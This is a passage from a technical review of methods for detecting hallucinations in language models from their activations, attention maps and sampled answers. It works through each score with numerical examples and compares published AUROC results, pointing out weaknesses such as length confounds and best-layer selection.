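There is even less evidence for matrix entropy. Yeats and colleagues note that others had used it to study the information in activations but not to detect hallucinations. They chose it as a natural measure of how diffuse the activations are, but did not explain specifically why falsehood should raise it. Their controlled test mainly shows that matrix entropy and the hidden score respond to different flaws. *EigenTrack* (2025) also uses the entropy of normalised eigenvalues, but as one of 22 features that it tracks over time and passes to a trained recurrent classifier. EigenTrack's accuracy is therefore little evidence of how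 well matrix entropy works without labels.

### The D-Score and the idea of conflict

Raimondi and colleagues suggest a more specific reason to expect a change. When a text contradicts something the model represents, the activations may carry both the content of the claim and some trace of counter-evidence, doubt or correction. If the trace lies in directions that the content doesn't use, the activations spread across more directions.

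They prove a simple version of this. If the activations are S + C, where S is the coherent part and C the conflict, and the singular directions of S are perpendicular to those of C, then the singular values of the sum are those of S together with those of C. Suppose S has the values 8, 4, 2 and 1, and C has 3 and 1. With τ = 5, the cutoff is 8/5 = 1.6. The D-Score of S alone is 3, and adding C raises it to 4, because only the larger of C's two values is above the cutoff.

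The proof assumes that conflict takes this form, and Raimondi and colleagues call the perpendicularity an idealisation. The mathematics is not specific to conflict, so a change of subject halfway through a true answer could also add strong new directions.

On FAVA-Annotation, the D-Score beat the hidden score on all three models, with AUROCs of 0.629 on Llama-2-7B, 0.639 on Vicuna-7B and 0.670 on Llama-3-8B. Its AUROCs on RAGTruth summaries were also higher, at 0.573, 0.602 and 0.615 against the hidden score's 0.541, 0.519 and 0.550. These are again best-layer results, and a working detector would also need labelled data to set τ and the threshold.

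Raimondi and colleagues also tested whether conflict was responsible. They asked each model directly whether a passage contained a hallucination, then dropped the false passages that the model failed to flag. If the D-Score responds to conflict, it should do better on the remaining passages. It rose from 0.670 to 0.725 on Llama-3-8B but only from 0.639 to 0.655 on Vicuna-7B, and it stayed at 0.63 on Llama-2-7B. The Llama-3-8B subset had just 118 passages, so even the largest gain could be due to chance. The test would be worth repeating on a few thousand passages with matched lengths.

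### The attention score

The attention module in each layer has several heads. For each token, a head divides a total weight of one among that token and the tokens before it. These weights form a triangular matrix, the attention map, with zeros for later tokens. Because the map is triangular, its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries, which are the weights of each token on itself. Sriramanan and colleagues define the attention score as the mean logarithm of these self-weights, averaged over the heads in a layer.

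If three tokens attend to themselves with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the logarithms are 0, −0.69 and −2.30, and the score is their mean, −1.00. The first token's weight is always 1 because it can attend only to itself. Later tokens can divide their attention among more tokens, so the score also depends on length. If every token spread its attention evenly, the score would be −1.51 for a 10-token text and −3.64 for a 100-token one.

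The reasoning is the same as for the hidden score, and the direction again comes from observation. In one example, Sriramanan and colleagues compare two versions of an article about a television programme. The mean log self-weight is −6.60 in the true version, which has "The Discovery Channel", and −5.83 in the false version, which has "The National Geographic Channel". Self-attention is higher in the false version, so a high score counts as a warning. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) uses the opposite interpretation, in which high self-attention suggests that the model is building coherently on its previous inference and low self-attention may indicate a hallucination. The paper uses labelled validation data to choose the layer and threshold. Both interpretations sound reasonable, which suggests that the theory behind the score doesn't determine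 which direction is right.

The attention score performed best among the single-text scores on FAVA-Annotation. Raimondi and colleagues left it out of their comparison, but the published results compare as follows.

| AUROC, best layer | FAVA, Llama-2-7B | FAVA, Vicuna-7B | FAVA, Llama-3-8B | RAGTruth summaries, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.584 | 0.582 | 0.571 | 0.541 |
| D-Score | 0.629 | 0.639 | 0.670 | 0.573 |
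| Attention score | 0.723 | 0.717 | 0.682 | 0.542 |

The attention score's lead on FAVA-Annotation is probably somewhat exaggerated. It varies sharply from layer to layer, so it benefits more than the hidden score from picking the best layer. Sriramanan and colleagues found that as few as five labelled pairs showed the general trend across layers, and they recommend layers 19 to 23 of a 32-layer model. They also trained ordinary classifiers on the activations, which reached only 0.56 to 0.57, but these learned from only about 200 passages, so the comparison doesn't show what a well-trained probe can do. The attention score's clearest advantage is speed, since computing it for all 32 layers took 0.22 seconds per passage, compared with 2.72 seconds for the hidden score and more than a minute for methods that sample several answers.

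The attention score uses only the diagonal of the attention map, so it doesn't show where the rest of the attention goes. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) tries to recover some of this information with the Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the tokens in an attention map connect. According to *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), the Laplacian's eigenvalues reflect how strongly a token acts as an attention sink (a token that receives heavy attention from other tokens), minus its attention to itself.

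In tests with three models, the difference between true and false answers was statistically significant in more heads for the Laplacian eigenvalues than for the attention log-determinant. However, the test counted each head's ten largest eigenvalues as separate examples. Having ten times as many examples makes significance easier to reach, so the result doesn't establish that the Laplacian eigenvalues separate the answers better.

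### Topological divergence between prompt and answer

When the prompt contains the facts, as it does when a system retrieves documents before answering, a faithful answer should draw on them. Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, measure how closely an answer's tokens attach to the prompt. They treat the tokens as points in a network and set the distance between two tokens to one minus the attention weight between them, so stronger attention means a shorter distance. They set all distances within the prompt to zero, so the prompt forms a single block.

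The measure comes from topology, the study of properties such as whether a shape is in one piece. A connected component is a group of points joined by links. At first, the only links are between prompt tokens, so each answer token is its own component. The method then raises a threshold from zero and links two tokens once the threshold reaches the distance between them. When a link joins two components, they merge into one. The topological divergence is the sum of the thresholds at which these mergers happen.

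Suppose an answer has three tokens, A, B and C. A's largest attention weight on any prompt token is 0.6, a distance of 0.4. B's weight on A is 0.7, a distance of 0.3, and its weight on each prompt token is at most 0.1. C's weight on B is 0.3, a distance of 0.7, and its largest weight on any prompt token is 0.2, a distance of 0.8.

1. At 0.3, A and B merge.
2. At 0.4, the pair joins the prompt through A.
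3. At 0.7, C joins through B, and everything is connected.

The divergence is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.4, or 0.47 per answer token. If A's strongest attention to the prompt falls to 0.1, A and B still merge at 0.3 and C still joins them at 0.7, but the group reaches the prompt only at 0.8, through C. The divergence then rises to 1.8, or 0.60 per token. Bazarova and colleagues prove that the divergence equals the total length of the shortest set of links that attaches every answer token to the prompt.

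The measure counts only the strongest links, so an answer that draws a little from each of many prompt tokens can look detached even if most of its attention goes to the prompt. The measure also has a clear rationale only when the prompt contains the evidence. For a trivia question with no documents, a true answer is no more grounded in the prompt than a false one.

The main choice is which heads to use, and Bazarova and colleagues use labels to make it. They rank the heads by how much higher their divergence is on false answers than on true ones in a small labelled set, then take up to ten of the best and average their divergences. They used 100 labelled examples in most tests, and 50 did nearly as well. Many of the selected heads were copying heads, which find earlier occurrences of a pattern and repeat what followed. Researchers can identify copying heads without examples of hallucination,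 so Bazarova and colleagues also built a label-free version that averages the four strongest. The table compares both versions with two baselines on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage, and on MS MARCO, which asks for longer answers.

| AUROC | Llama-2-7B, CoQA | Llama-2-7B, MS MARCO | Mistral-7B, CoQA | Mistral-7B, MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence, heads chosen with labels | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
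| Divergence, four copying heads | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Maximum entropy of token probabilities | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| LLM-Check | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

The label-free version did impressively well on CoQA but slightly worse than the entropy of the model's output on MS MARCO. Across all five models, the version with labels scored 0.77 to 0.96 on SQuAD, another set of questions about passages, but 0.56 to 0.69 on summaries. A good summary rephrases its source, so copying heads may have less to copy.

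In the selected heads, tokens in false answers often attended strongly to the first token of the text, which does not fit the explanation neatly. Copying heads tend to do this when there is nothing to copy, but the first token belongs to the prompt, so strong attention to it is a short link and should lower the divergence. Presumably the links in faithful answers are even stronger.

Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey (2026) extend the topological approach in *HalluZig* by tracking how loops in the attention network form and break up from layer to layer. They expected false answers to produce many short-lived loops. Their best version reached 0.82 to 0.83 on FAVA-Annotation, well above the attention score. However, it needs labels because it feeds the loops' lifetimes to a trained classifier.

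### HIDE and the dependence between input and output

Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *HIDE and Seek*, also compare the prompt with the answer, but through activations. They propose that a sound answer's representations depend statistically on those of the input, and that this dependence weakens when a model hallucinates. Their score, HIDE, works in four steps:

1. Pick up to 20 keywords from the prompt and the same number from the answer, using an automatic keyword extractor. If either text is shorter than that, use fewer.
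2. Take the keywords' activations at the middle layer.
3. Compute the similarity of every pair of prompt keywords as exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between their activations. Identical activations get 1, and distant ones get close to 0. Do the same for the answer keywords.
4. Compare the two tables of similarities with a version of the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). HSIC is high when items that are alike in one table are also alike in the other.

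A low score counts as a sign of hallucination. Chatterjee and colleagues chose the layer in advance, without labels, but used labels to set the thresholds. The best thresholds ranged from 0.08 to 0.19 across six models and four datasets, and averaged 0.12.

With Llama-3-8B, the AUROC was 0.70 on RACE and 0.77 on SQuAD, which both ask questions about passages, 0.79 on Natural Questions and 0.66 on TriviaQA. EigenScore, which needed five sampled answers, scored 0.54, 0.67, 0.64 and 0.81 on the same sets. These results are strong for a method that needs one answer and no training, but there are reasons to doubt that they reflect dependence between the prompt and the answer.

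HSIC applies to paired observations, such as the height and weight of the same person. But HIDE selects keywords from the prompt and the answer independently, so the third keyword from the prompt need not correspond to the third keyword from the answer.

A more serious doubt is that the score may not depend on the activations. Chatterjee and colleagues changed the denominators in the standard estimator so that it would work with very few keywords. If all the similarities in both tables are close to 1, their version reduces to (n − 1)/n², where *n* is the number of keywords. This gives 0.25 for two keywords, 0.12 for seven and 0.05 for twenty. The score then depends only on the number of keywords, which for most questions means the length of the answer.

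Several of their findings suggest that this is close to what happened. When they tried a standard version of HSIC, which is zero if all similarities are equal, its values never exceeded 0.00000000003. HIDE scores ran from 0 to 0.25, exactly the range of (n − 1)/n². The AUROC hardly changed across layers, across most of the other similarity functions they tried, or when they varied γ by a factor of a million. The average threshold of 0.12 corresponds to seven keywords, so the rule would flag most answers with more keywords than that.

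Such a rule could still score well, because the labels also penalise length. Chatterjee and colleagues marked an answer as correct if it closely matched a reference answer, so a short correct answer followed by extra text would be marked wrong. The rule would fail on correct one-word answers, because the formula gives them zero, the lowest possible score. This happened on TriviaQA when Llama-3-8B correctly answered "Greece" to a question about the setting of *Captain Corelli's Mandolin*. Ranking the same answers by keyword count alone would show how much, if anything, the activations add.

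## Activation norms and movement between layers

The hidden score depends on both the lengths and the directions of an answer's token vectors. A simpler score uses only the length of an activation, also called its L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, the vector (3, 4) has a norm of 5. The norm is a natural candidate for a trust score because it can affect a model's confidence through a known mechanism. Related scores measure how far an activation moves from one layer or token to the next.

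### How extra length lowers confidence

Just before producing its output, a model applies layer normalisation to the final activation. The usual version subtracts the average of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, so all activations end up about the same length. A matrix called the unembedding then computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The last step turns the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits and become more even as those differences shrink.

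Suppose an activation has three entries. The unembedding uses the first as the logit for "Canberra" and the second as the logit for "Sydney", and it ignores the third. To keep the arithmetic simple, let normalisation only rescale the vector to length 10. The activation (4, 3, 0) has length 5, so it becomes (8, 6, 0). The logits differ by 2, which gives Canberra a probability of 88%. If part of the model then writes 12 into the third entry, the length rises to 13 and the rescaled vector is about (3.1, 2.3, 9.2). The logits now differ by only 0.77, so Canberra is still the most likely answer, but its probability drops to 68%.

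*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports neurons that work this way. A neuron is one unit of a layer's per-token network, and it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly it fires. The paper's "entropy neurons" are in the last layer and have unusually large output weights, yet they barely change the logits directly. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 entries, and its unembedding maps about a dozen directions in that space to almost zero. The six entropy neurons studied write almost exclusively into those directions.

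### Removing the neurons, with and without normalisation

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues ablated one neuron at a time, replacing its output with its average, and measured the change in the model's loss, the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. They then repeated the ablation with normalisation's divisor frozen at its original value. In the example above, freezing the divisor would keep Canberra at 88% whatever the third entry was.

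Freezing the divisor removed much of the entropy neurons' effect, and in some cases nearly all of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. About 80% of the entropy neurons' effect depended on normalisation in GPT-2 Small, Llama-2-7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% did in Pythia and Gemma.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed normalisation from GPT-2 models. They replaced each varying divisor with a fixed average, one at a time, fine-tuning the model as they went. Ablating any of the top three entropy neurons increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without normalisation. The effect was also weaker in a control model that kept normalisation but had the same amount of fine-tuning, so fine-tuning explains part of the change.

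The model without normalisation was also more confident. The average entropy of its predictions, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over tokens, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy widened, probably from 0.019 to 0.034 (the paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but gives its confidence interval as 0.018 to 0.020). Baroni and colleagues think the loss of the entropy neurons is unlikely to explain all of this.

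Length can therefore change confidence, but it is harder to infer confidence from length, partly because entropy neurons often fire when the model is already very confident. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens repeated twice, so that it could predict the second copy by copying the first. The strongest entropy neuron fired more during the second copy, and holding it at its earlier average reduced the entropy by up to 70%. A long activation may thus accompany a confident prediction that the neuron is making less confident. This adjustment slightly increases the loss when the prediction is right but greatly reduces it when the prediction is wrong.

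Confidence can also change without a change in activation norm. Stolfo and colleagues found other neurons that act directly on the logits, pushing predictions towards or away from overall token frequencies. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with similar properties. It concluded that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence between the base and post-trained models.

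### Names the model does not recognise

Vector length may also carry information before the first layer, where the model looks up a fixed vector, the input embedding, for each token. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested whether the norm, or length, of this embedding reveals unfamiliar names. They gave Gemma 2-2B-it, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, 50 questions about invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 matched questions about real ones.

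The invented names tended to have shorter embeddings, and classifying by norm was correct for 83% of the 100 questions (95% confidence interval about 74% to 89%). That figure is somewhat optimistic if the team chose the cutoff on the same questions. A single neuron in layer 15 reached 88%. The entropy of the five most likely tokens, read from layer 25, had an AUROC of 0.913, and a trained probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards.

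Each norm is computed for a single token, but an invented name usually spans several. Gemma's late layers predicted "Nor" as the start of its answer about Norlandia, which suggests that the tokenizer splits the name into fragments. A fragment has the same embedding in a real name as in an invented one. The 83% may therefore partly reflect which names the tokenizer splits.

Even a perfect test for unfamiliar names would miss most falsehoods. "Sydney" has the same input embedding whether the sentence correctly calls it a city or wrongly calls it the capital of Australia. An unfamiliar name doesn't guarantee a false answer either. Gemma made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities, but Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct refused every one. Flagging invented names as hallucinations would have produced only false alarms on that model.

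### Knowledge or word frequency?

Familiar names are also common in training text, so a norm that appears to measure knowledge may only measure frequency. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) describes how frequency can affect norms. Training often includes weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero. If a model has separate embedding tables for input and output, a token that rarely appears in the input gets few other updates to its input embedding, so the embedding shrinks. The paper uses small norms to find tokens that a model has barely been trained on.

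Other studies find the opposite relationship. According to *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026), earlier research showed that frequent tokens have much smaller norms than rare ones. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports a rank correlation of −0.63 between a token's frequency and the variance of its embedding's entries, which is closely related to the squared norm.

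The relationship between token frequency and embedding norm can differ even between versions of one model. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) examined OLMo-1B early in training. When the model used one embedding table for both input and output, norms rose with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell. With separate tables, the input norms had barely moved from their starting values of around 0.8 to 1.0.

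An embedding with a small norm could indicate a rare token in one model and a very common one in another, so researchers would have to determine what a small norm means in each model. To separate the effect of knowing a name from that of token frequency, they could pair each invented name with an obscure real one made of equally common tokens. If the norms still differed between real and invented names, token frequency would not explain the difference.

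### A controlled test on GPT-2

Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, tried to induce three kinds of failure in GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. There were 15 prompts for each:

- **Weak context:** openings that say almost nothing, such as "It is".
- **Ambiguity:** openings with two possible subjects, such as "She picked up the bat and".
- **Coverage gaps:** technical combinations that the model had almost certainly never seen, such as "Applying Khovanov homology to categorified quantum groups".

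The model continued each prompt for 60 tokens. Korun repeated this with 20 random seeds, then compared the prompts by the average norm of the generated tokens' input embeddings and by the average norm of the last-layer activations that produced those tokens.

| | Weak context | Ambiguity | Coverage gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean input-embedding norm | 3.112 | 3.112 | 3.223 |
| Mean last-layer activation norm | 245.8 | 243.6 | 237.3 |

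Only the coverage-gap prompts stood out. Their input embeddings had the highest average norm in all 20 runs, and the difference from the ambiguous prompts was statistically significant in 18 runs, or 14 after correcting for multiple comparisons. Their last-layer activations had the lowest average norm in 19 runs, but the differences were significant in only three or four. The typical effect sizes correspond to AUROCs of about 0.80 for the embeddings and 0.64 for the activations. These AUROCs measure how well the norm separates two kinds of prompt, which is easier than separating true answers from false ones.

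Korun attributes the larger embedding norms to rarer vocabulary and the smaller activation norms to lower internal confidence. The first explanation fits the studies in which rare tokens have longer embeddings. The second is more speculative, because the prompts contain rare or made-up words, which might shorten the activations regardless of the model's confidence. Nobody checked which continuations were false. The 20 runs also reused the same 45 prompts, so they show that the result holds across random variation in generation, but not whether it would hold for other prompts.

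In this experiment, significant results became 4 to 16 times as common when Korun treated each of the roughly 900 tokens per group as a separate observation. In one comparison of cluster similarity, they rose from 1 of 20 runs to 16 of 20. Tokens from the same text resemble one another, so 900 of them carry much less information than 900 separate prompts would.

The failure to separate weak context from ambiguity may be specific to small models. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found no hallucination signal in the activations of models below 400 million parameters, even with trained probes. But the positive evidence for norms also comes from small models, and neither Korun nor Galeone and colleagues scored a model's true and false answers by the plain length of its activations. That comparison would take little compute on a current model, and until it is run, the norm's value as a hallucination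 detector is unknown.

### The path through the layers

There is more direct evidence for scores that measure movement. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation*, average an answer's token activations at each layer, which gives one point per layer. The sequence of points from the input embedding h(0) to the last layer h(L) is the chain of embedding. For each step they compute two quantities:

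- the change in magnitude, M, which is the distance ‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖
- the change in angle, A, between h(l) and h(l+1)

The first score, CoE-R, divides each step's distance M and angle A by the corresponding change from h(0) directly to h(L), averages each over the steps, and subtracts the average relative angle from the average relative distance. A high score counts as a sign of a correct answer. The second score, CoE-C, treats each step as an arrow with the raw distance M as its length and A as its direction, averages the arrows, and takes the length of the result.

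Suppose a two-layer model starts at (2, 0) and ends at (0, 2), a direct distance of 2.83 and an angle of 90°. If the middle point is (2, 2), each step has length 2 and turns 45°. The average relative distance is 2/2.83 = 0.71 and the average relative angle is 45/90 = 0.50, so CoE-R is 0.21. Other middle points give different scores:

| Middle point | Relative distance | Relative angle | CoE-R | CoE-C |
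|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 2.00 |
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.41 |
| (1, −1) | 0.81 | 1.00 | −0.19 | 1.73 |

A detour away from the origin raises both scores. A path that swings back and forth gets the lowest CoE-R but not the lowest CoE-C. Adding the same amount to every angle would rotate all the arrows together and leave CoE-C unchanged, so CoE-C penalises differences between the angles more than their size. Multiplying all activations by ten would multiply CoE-C by ten but leave CoE-R unchanged.

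Wang, Zhang and colleagues chose the orientation after comparing correct and incorrect answers from Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The correct ones took longer detours and turned less. They liken this to slow, deliberate thinking in people, but the analogy doesn't explain why the activations behave this way. They then tested seven instruction-tuned models in four domains. The table shows the average AUROCs.

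| | CoE-R | CoE-C | Entropy of token probabilities | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.694 | 0.752 | 0.661 | 0.479 |
| Reasoning | 0.632 | 0.635 | 0.552 | 0.519 |
| Knowledge | 0.637 | 0.639 | 0.549 | 0.525 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.590 | 0.593 |

On average, both scores beat the alternatives while needing only one generated answer and almost no extra computation. But on mathematics with Qwen1.5-7B, CoE-R scored 0.384, which means its orientation was wrong for that model, while CoE-C reached 0.772. The best result for either score was 0.843, on mathematics with Qwen2-72B.

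### Movement from token to token

Activations also trace a path from one token to the next. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how sharply this path bends in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. In the middle layers, sharper bends were associated with higher entropy in the next-token probabilities. This links the path's shape to uncertainty, but not to whether the text is true.

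Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, combine both kinds of movement in a score called StALT. They designed it for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. For each token, the method works as follows:

1. Measure how far the activation at each layer has moved since the previous token.
2. Measure how far the current token's activation moved to reach each layer from the layer below.
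3. Average the distances from step 1, giving exponentially more weight to layers with larger distances in step 2.

StALT averages the per-token results, and a high value counts as a sign of a correct answer. If two layers have step-2 distances of 1 and 3, their weights are 0.12 and 0.88. If their step-1 distances are 10 and 20, the weighted average for that token is 18.8. At the default setting, a gap of 10 between the step-2 distances would give one layer more than 99.99% of the weight, so the score may often depend on a single layer per token.

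Furuya and Tanimura also retested CoE and compared both methods with a very simple rule, that shorter outputs are more likely to be correct. These are the AUROCs on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems:

| | CoE-R | StALT | Fewer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
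| gpt-oss-20b | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

The CoE-R and CoE-C scores each run in the wrong direction on four of the first five models, all of which are reasoning models. If labels were used to reverse the scores, CoE-R would reach a respectable 0.71 on Qwen3-8B.

StALT avoids this reversal but is hardly better than counting tokens. To check whether it only reflects length, Furuya and Tanimura grouped Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 answers into length bands, and StALT still predicted correctness within them. This is good evidence that StALT carries some information beyond length, though it comes from one model on one dataset. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, StALT did slightly better than the token count on all three Qwen3 models but clearly worse on gpt-oss-20b, scoring 0.60 against 0.77.

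The movement signal also seems weakest in subjects that depend more on recall, where factual hallucination matters most. In Qwen3-0.6B, correct and incorrect answers differed most in mathematics and the sciences, and much less in subjects such as history and law. Fine-tuning can also shift the score, as it does with local intrinsic dimension. When Furuya and Tanimura fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on worked solutions and tested it on the same problems, accuracy rose slightly while StALT fell steadily.

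## Disagreement among sampled answers and distance from decision boundaries

When a model is uncertain, its answers to the same question may vary, so its uncertainty can be measured by sampling several answers and checking how far apart they are. Another method takes less compute because it uses a single answer and measures how close the model came to choosing different tokens while generating it.

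### Semantic entropy

Sampling methods are usually compared with semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They aimed to detect "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.

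Answers can also differ only in wording, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes how the method allows for this:

1. Sample several answers. Farquhar and colleagues used ten in their main tests.
2. Group the answers by meaning. An answer joins a group if it and a member of that group each imply the other, according to a language model. Otherwise it starts a new group.
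3. Compute the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p_c log p_c, where p_c is the share of answers in group *c*.

If six of ten answers are Canberra, three are Sydney and one is Melbourne, the entropy is 0.90. If all ten are the same, it is zero. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives another version of the formula that weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. Farquhar and colleagues found that simple counting works about as well.

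Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691, and a probe trained on labelled answers scored 0.687. The grouping can fail. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method put the two dates in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

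### EigenScore

Semantic entropy ignores how different the groups are. Ten answers split evenly between Canberra and Sydney get the same entropy as ten split between Canberra and Paris. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, use the model's activations to measure these differences. Their EigenScore works as follows:

1. Sample *K* answers, usually ten.
2. For each answer, take the last token's activation at the middle layer.
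3. From each of these vectors, subtract the average of its own entries.
4. Build a *K*-by-*K* table, Σ, of the inner products between the vectors.
5. Add a small constant, α = 0.001, to each entry on the diagonal.
6. Find the eigenvalues λ_i of the result and average their logarithms.

EigenScore = (1/K) · log det(Σ + αI) = (1/K) · Σ log λ_i, where I is the identity matrix. A high score is treated as a sign of possible hallucination.

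If three answers have vectors of length one after step 3, and every pair has an inner product of *r*, the eigenvalues of the table are 1 + 2*r*, 1 − *r* and 1 − *r*. For near-identical answers, *r* is close to 1. The scores below use base-10 logarithms, which match the scores Chen and colleagues report.

| Three answers | r | Eigenvalues after adding 0.001 | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 3.001, 0.001, 0.001 | −1.84 |
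| Near-identical | 0.99 | 2.981, 0.011, 0.011 | −1.15 |
| Scattered | 0.2 | 1.401, 0.801, 0.801 | −0.02 |

Without the added constant, identical answers would have two eigenvalues of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

Chen and colleagues justify the score using the entropy of a Gaussian distribution. In one dimension, a Gaussian with variance λ has entropy ½ log λ plus a constant. In several dimensions, the eigenvalues λ_i of the covariance matrix are the variances along perpendicular axes, and the entropies along those axes add up to ½ Σ log λ_i plus a constant. More varied answers should therefore have higher entropy and a higher EigenScore.

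The link is inexact because step 3 does not subtract the average answer. An ordinary covariance matrix measures variation around that average, so it would be zero for identical answers, whereas the matrix from step 3 would still have one large eigenvalue. EigenScore is therefore close to the hidden score, but uses one vector per answer instead of one per token.

The score also depends on wording. In the examples that Chen and colleagues print, the number of eigenvalues above 0.001 matches the number of different texts among the ten answers. Raising one eigenvalue from 0.001 to 0.1 adds 0.2 to the score, and raising it to 1 instead adds only 0.3, so a small change of wording can matter almost as much as a change of meaning. LLaMA-7B was asked when the Catholic Church stopped saying mass in Latin, and nine of its ten answers gave 1969, but in five different wordings. Its score of −1.59 was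 above the warning threshold of −1.74. The warning counted as correct because the reference answer was "from 1967 onwards", but perfect grouping by meaning would have given a semantic entropy of only 0.33.

### The INSIDE experiments

Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore with LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B on four question-answering datasets. They marked an answer as correct if it was similar enough to a reference answer. The table compares EigenScore with the word overlap among the ten answers and with perplexity, which measures how improbable the tokens of a single answer were under the model.

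| AUROC, LLaMA-7B | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.765 | 0.827 |
| Word overlap | 0.748 | 0.749 | 0.738 | 0.826 |
| Perplexity | 0.641 | 0.575 | 0.740 | 0.836 |

EigenScore had a clear lead on CoQA and SQuAD, where answers tend to be longer. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words, perplexity with one answer did slightly better than EigenScore with ten. EigenScore also beat semantic entropy on CoQA, by 0.712 to 0.649 with LLaMA-7B and five samples. However, Chen and colleagues took the semantic entropy figure from another paper, so the two methods may not have scored the same answers.

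Activations from the middle layers worked much better than those from the first or last layers. Accuracy improved with more samples up to about 15 and then levelled off. It dropped sharply when the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, rose above 1.

### Clipping extreme activations

Comparing sampled answers can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Chen and colleagues noticed that the second-to-last layer produces many extreme values, and suspected that these make the model overconfident. In one example, a model asked who sang on "The Great Gig in the Sky" kept answering Freddie Mercury (the singer was Clare Torry). There were 15 extreme values on average. When there were few, the wrong answers varied more.

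Their remedy comes from work on image classifiers. They store the activations of 3,000 recent tokens and, for each entry of the activation vector, find the cutoffs for the highest and lowest 0.2% of values. As the model generates an answer, they replace any value beyond a cutoff with the cutoff.

Clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC by 0.006 to 0.012 in four tests. It also helped the word-overlap score, which doesn't use activations, so it must work at least partly by changing the answers. These overall gains don't show how many repeated errors clipping exposed. Clipping might also make some correct answers less consistent.

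### Geometric Volume

In *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2025) convert each answer's text into a vector with a separate embedding model, then measure the space that the vectors occupy. Because this method doesn't use the activations of the model that wrote the answers, it also works on models whose internals are private.

The method samples 20 answers, embeds them as vectors, and reduces each vector to 15 dimensions. It then finds 16 archetypes, extreme points near the edge of the cloud of answers. Each archetype must be a weighted average of the answers, and each answer must be close to a weighted average of the archetypes. The convex hull of the archetypes is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all.

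Geometric Volume is the logarithm of the hull's volume, divided by the hull's number of dimensions. If three archetypes in a plane lie at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3), the hull is a triangle with an area of 6, and the score is (log 6)/2 = 0.90. Moving the points ten times closer together reduces the area to 0.06 and the score to −1.41.

Phillips and colleagues prove that the entropy of any distribution inside a hull is at most the logarithm of the hull's volume. A small hull therefore guarantees low entropy, but entropy can also be low in a large hull if most of the answers are close together. Repeated answers can also reduce the volume to zero. For example, twenty answers with only five different texts span at most four dimensions, so they have no 15-dimensional volume.

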